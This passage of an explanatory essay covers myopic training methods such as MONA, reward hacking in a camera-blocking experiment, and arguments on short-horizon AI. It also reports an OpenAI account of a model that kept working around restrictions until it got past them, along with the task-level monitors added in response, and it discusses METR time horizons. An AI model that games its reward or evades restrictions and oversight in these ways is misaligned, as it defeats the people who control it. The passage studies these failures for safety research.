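If the overseer makes mistakes, the lookahead bound applies at a depth of one step. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and an overseer who is wrong by up to 0.1, the worst-case loss is 19.8 out of a possible 100. A deeper search could reduce that worst-case loss, but MONA doesn't allow one.

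The camera experiment shows this trade-off. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval scores, the one-step agent did the job less reliably. A somewhat longer horizon restored its performance, and even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon that worked well without any hacking. They could find this horizon because they knew how many steps it took to block the camera. Developers of real systems won't know how long the shortest harmful strategy is, so they would have to use a low estimate and accept some loss of performance.

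In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. The table compares his best result with figures from data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the job as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with near-perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a trained overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

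The last row is weak evidence that a realistic overseer makes MONA safe but nearly useless. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. His overseers were also very simple. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat, so the 0% isn't much evidence of safety. He reproduced the simpler value-iteration experiment himself, but the figures in the first two rows aren't an independent replication.

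Farquhar and colleagues use Go to explain what MONA might lose. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be excellent. An agent trained on human approval would have had trouble learning the move. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought this was a poor example because strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. He thought some openings discovered by Go programs were better examples, since their strength may become clear only about ten moves later.

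He suggested training a Go program with MONA, using the value function of a good amateur as the approval, and measuring how far the program surpasses the amateur. This would be a good test because the reward in Go is exactly right and search is known to help a lot. Lindner liked the idea and thought such a program might reach a significantly superhuman level if the approval was good enough, because people can recognise good moves they wouldn't have found themselves.

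Someone also has to supply approval for every step, and Lindner thought this would probably cost more than MONA saves in computing. But he said MONA agents sometimes learned from less data, because good first steps are easier to find when training rewards them directly.

Other researchers are trying to help agents learn more from final results. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the problem that a single reward at the end of a long task doesn't show which decisions earned it. Its method uses the outcome to estimate how much each step contributed, which is information MONA discards. If such methods make agents much better at long tasks, developers who use MONA will fall behind unless their overseers are very good.

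There is reasonable support for the claim that a short horizon sacrifices little performance when the reward is badly wrong or an overseer can easily recognise a good step. Nobody has shown this for hard tasks with a reliable reward. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they think monitoring and fixing bad behaviour is usually enough. They developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

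### Long-term work from short-horizon systems

Even if short-horizon systems are weaker, they may be good enough for much of the work people want from AI. Joe Carlsmith argues this about safety research in his report *Scheming AIs*. A system can write a paper, run a short experiment, look for bugs in a program or try to break another system's safeguards, and people can judge the result fairly quickly. None of these tasks obviously requires the system to pursue outcomes a year away.

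He also argues that a short-horizon system can help with a long-term goal. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. They ask an AI for the next step, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. The AI optimises only for the reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise good, honest suggestions, the AI gets the most reward by giving them, and the steps may add up to a plan that the person could not have written.

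In practice, Lindner would use the longest step in which the system can't do catastrophic harm and the overseer can still judge the work. For example, developers might stop a research agent after an hour to assess whether its approach is any good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

The main objection is that some goals may need a powerful AI that optimises directly for distant results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has argued that people may have to take drastic action to stop others from building a dangerous AI. His usual example of the technology needed is steerable nanotechnology. If people can neither devise nor check such a plan, approving it one step at a time won't help.

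Carlsmith takes the objection seriously but thinks it often comes from confusing a long-term task with a system that has long-term goals. The billion-dollar plan is long-term, but the AI that helps with it pursues only its next reward. If the AI fools the person, the likely result is a plan that looks good but doesn't work, rather than one designed to help the AI take over. That difference matters for safety, though a plan that doesn't work could still harm someone relying on it.

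Carlsmith accepts several other worries. Developers may be unable to ensure that a system's goals are short-term, and someone could easily turn a capable short-horizon system into a long-term one. Training a system directly on long-term results might also work better, and companies have a reason to try it because they want profits next year as well as today. He thinks people might well train such systems even if safety research doesn't need them.

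His argument is strongest for work that an expert can check faster than they can do it, such as a proof in Lean or a bug report. It is weaker for a business strategy, because the first steps may look equally sensible whether or not the whole plan will work. Barak and Edelman called business strategy a long-term goal for the same reason.

### Long tasks without a separate planner

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes took actions that its instructions or restricted environment didn't allow. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying until it found a way around it. In at least one case, each step could look acceptable by itself even though the whole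 sequence was not.

OpenAI attributes these failures to persistence. Its account involves no separate search module, so a cap on lookahead depth would have had nothing to limit. Shorter tasks with review between them would have given people more chances to step in, but the tasks might have had to be very short, because in one incident the model got past a restriction in only about an hour, the length of a step in Lindner's example.

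OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it, instead of checking each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access. This is OpenAI's account of its own model and includes no failure rates, so it shows that such behaviour happens but not how common it is.

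Forgetting was part of the problem. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and that training them to remember made them behave better. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes one way this can happen. An agent that runs out of room for its history replaces it with a summary, which may leave out a safety rule that hasn't come up yet. For example, an agent might be told never to delete customer records, then spend six hours on work that doesn't involve them. A summary of what mattered for that work could easily omit the rule just before the agent needs it. Bounded tasks help because each one can start with the full instructions.

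AI systems can complete much longer tasks than they used to. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a *50% time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing people on software and research tasks and giving the same tasks to the model, and publishes the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon is about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

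The highest figures are rough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) says even its enlarged set has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. METR also skips some models, so newer systems may manage longer tasks than its published figures show.

Of the three horizons, METR's figure is closest to task length. It doesn't measure how many future steps a model simulates or how heavily it weights distant rewards. It can rise just because a model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a task consists of steps that each take a person one minute, and a model gets each step wrong 0.1% of the time and can't recover from mistakes. If errors are independent, it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, so its time horizon is about 11.5 hours. Halving the error rate raises the horizon to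 about 23 hours, even if the model never plans more than one step ahead.

The length of a task is a poor guide to how much lookahead it needs. Copying 1,000 paper forms into a database might take a person 12 hours and require no lookahead, while a two-minute chess puzzle might require looking eight moves ahead.
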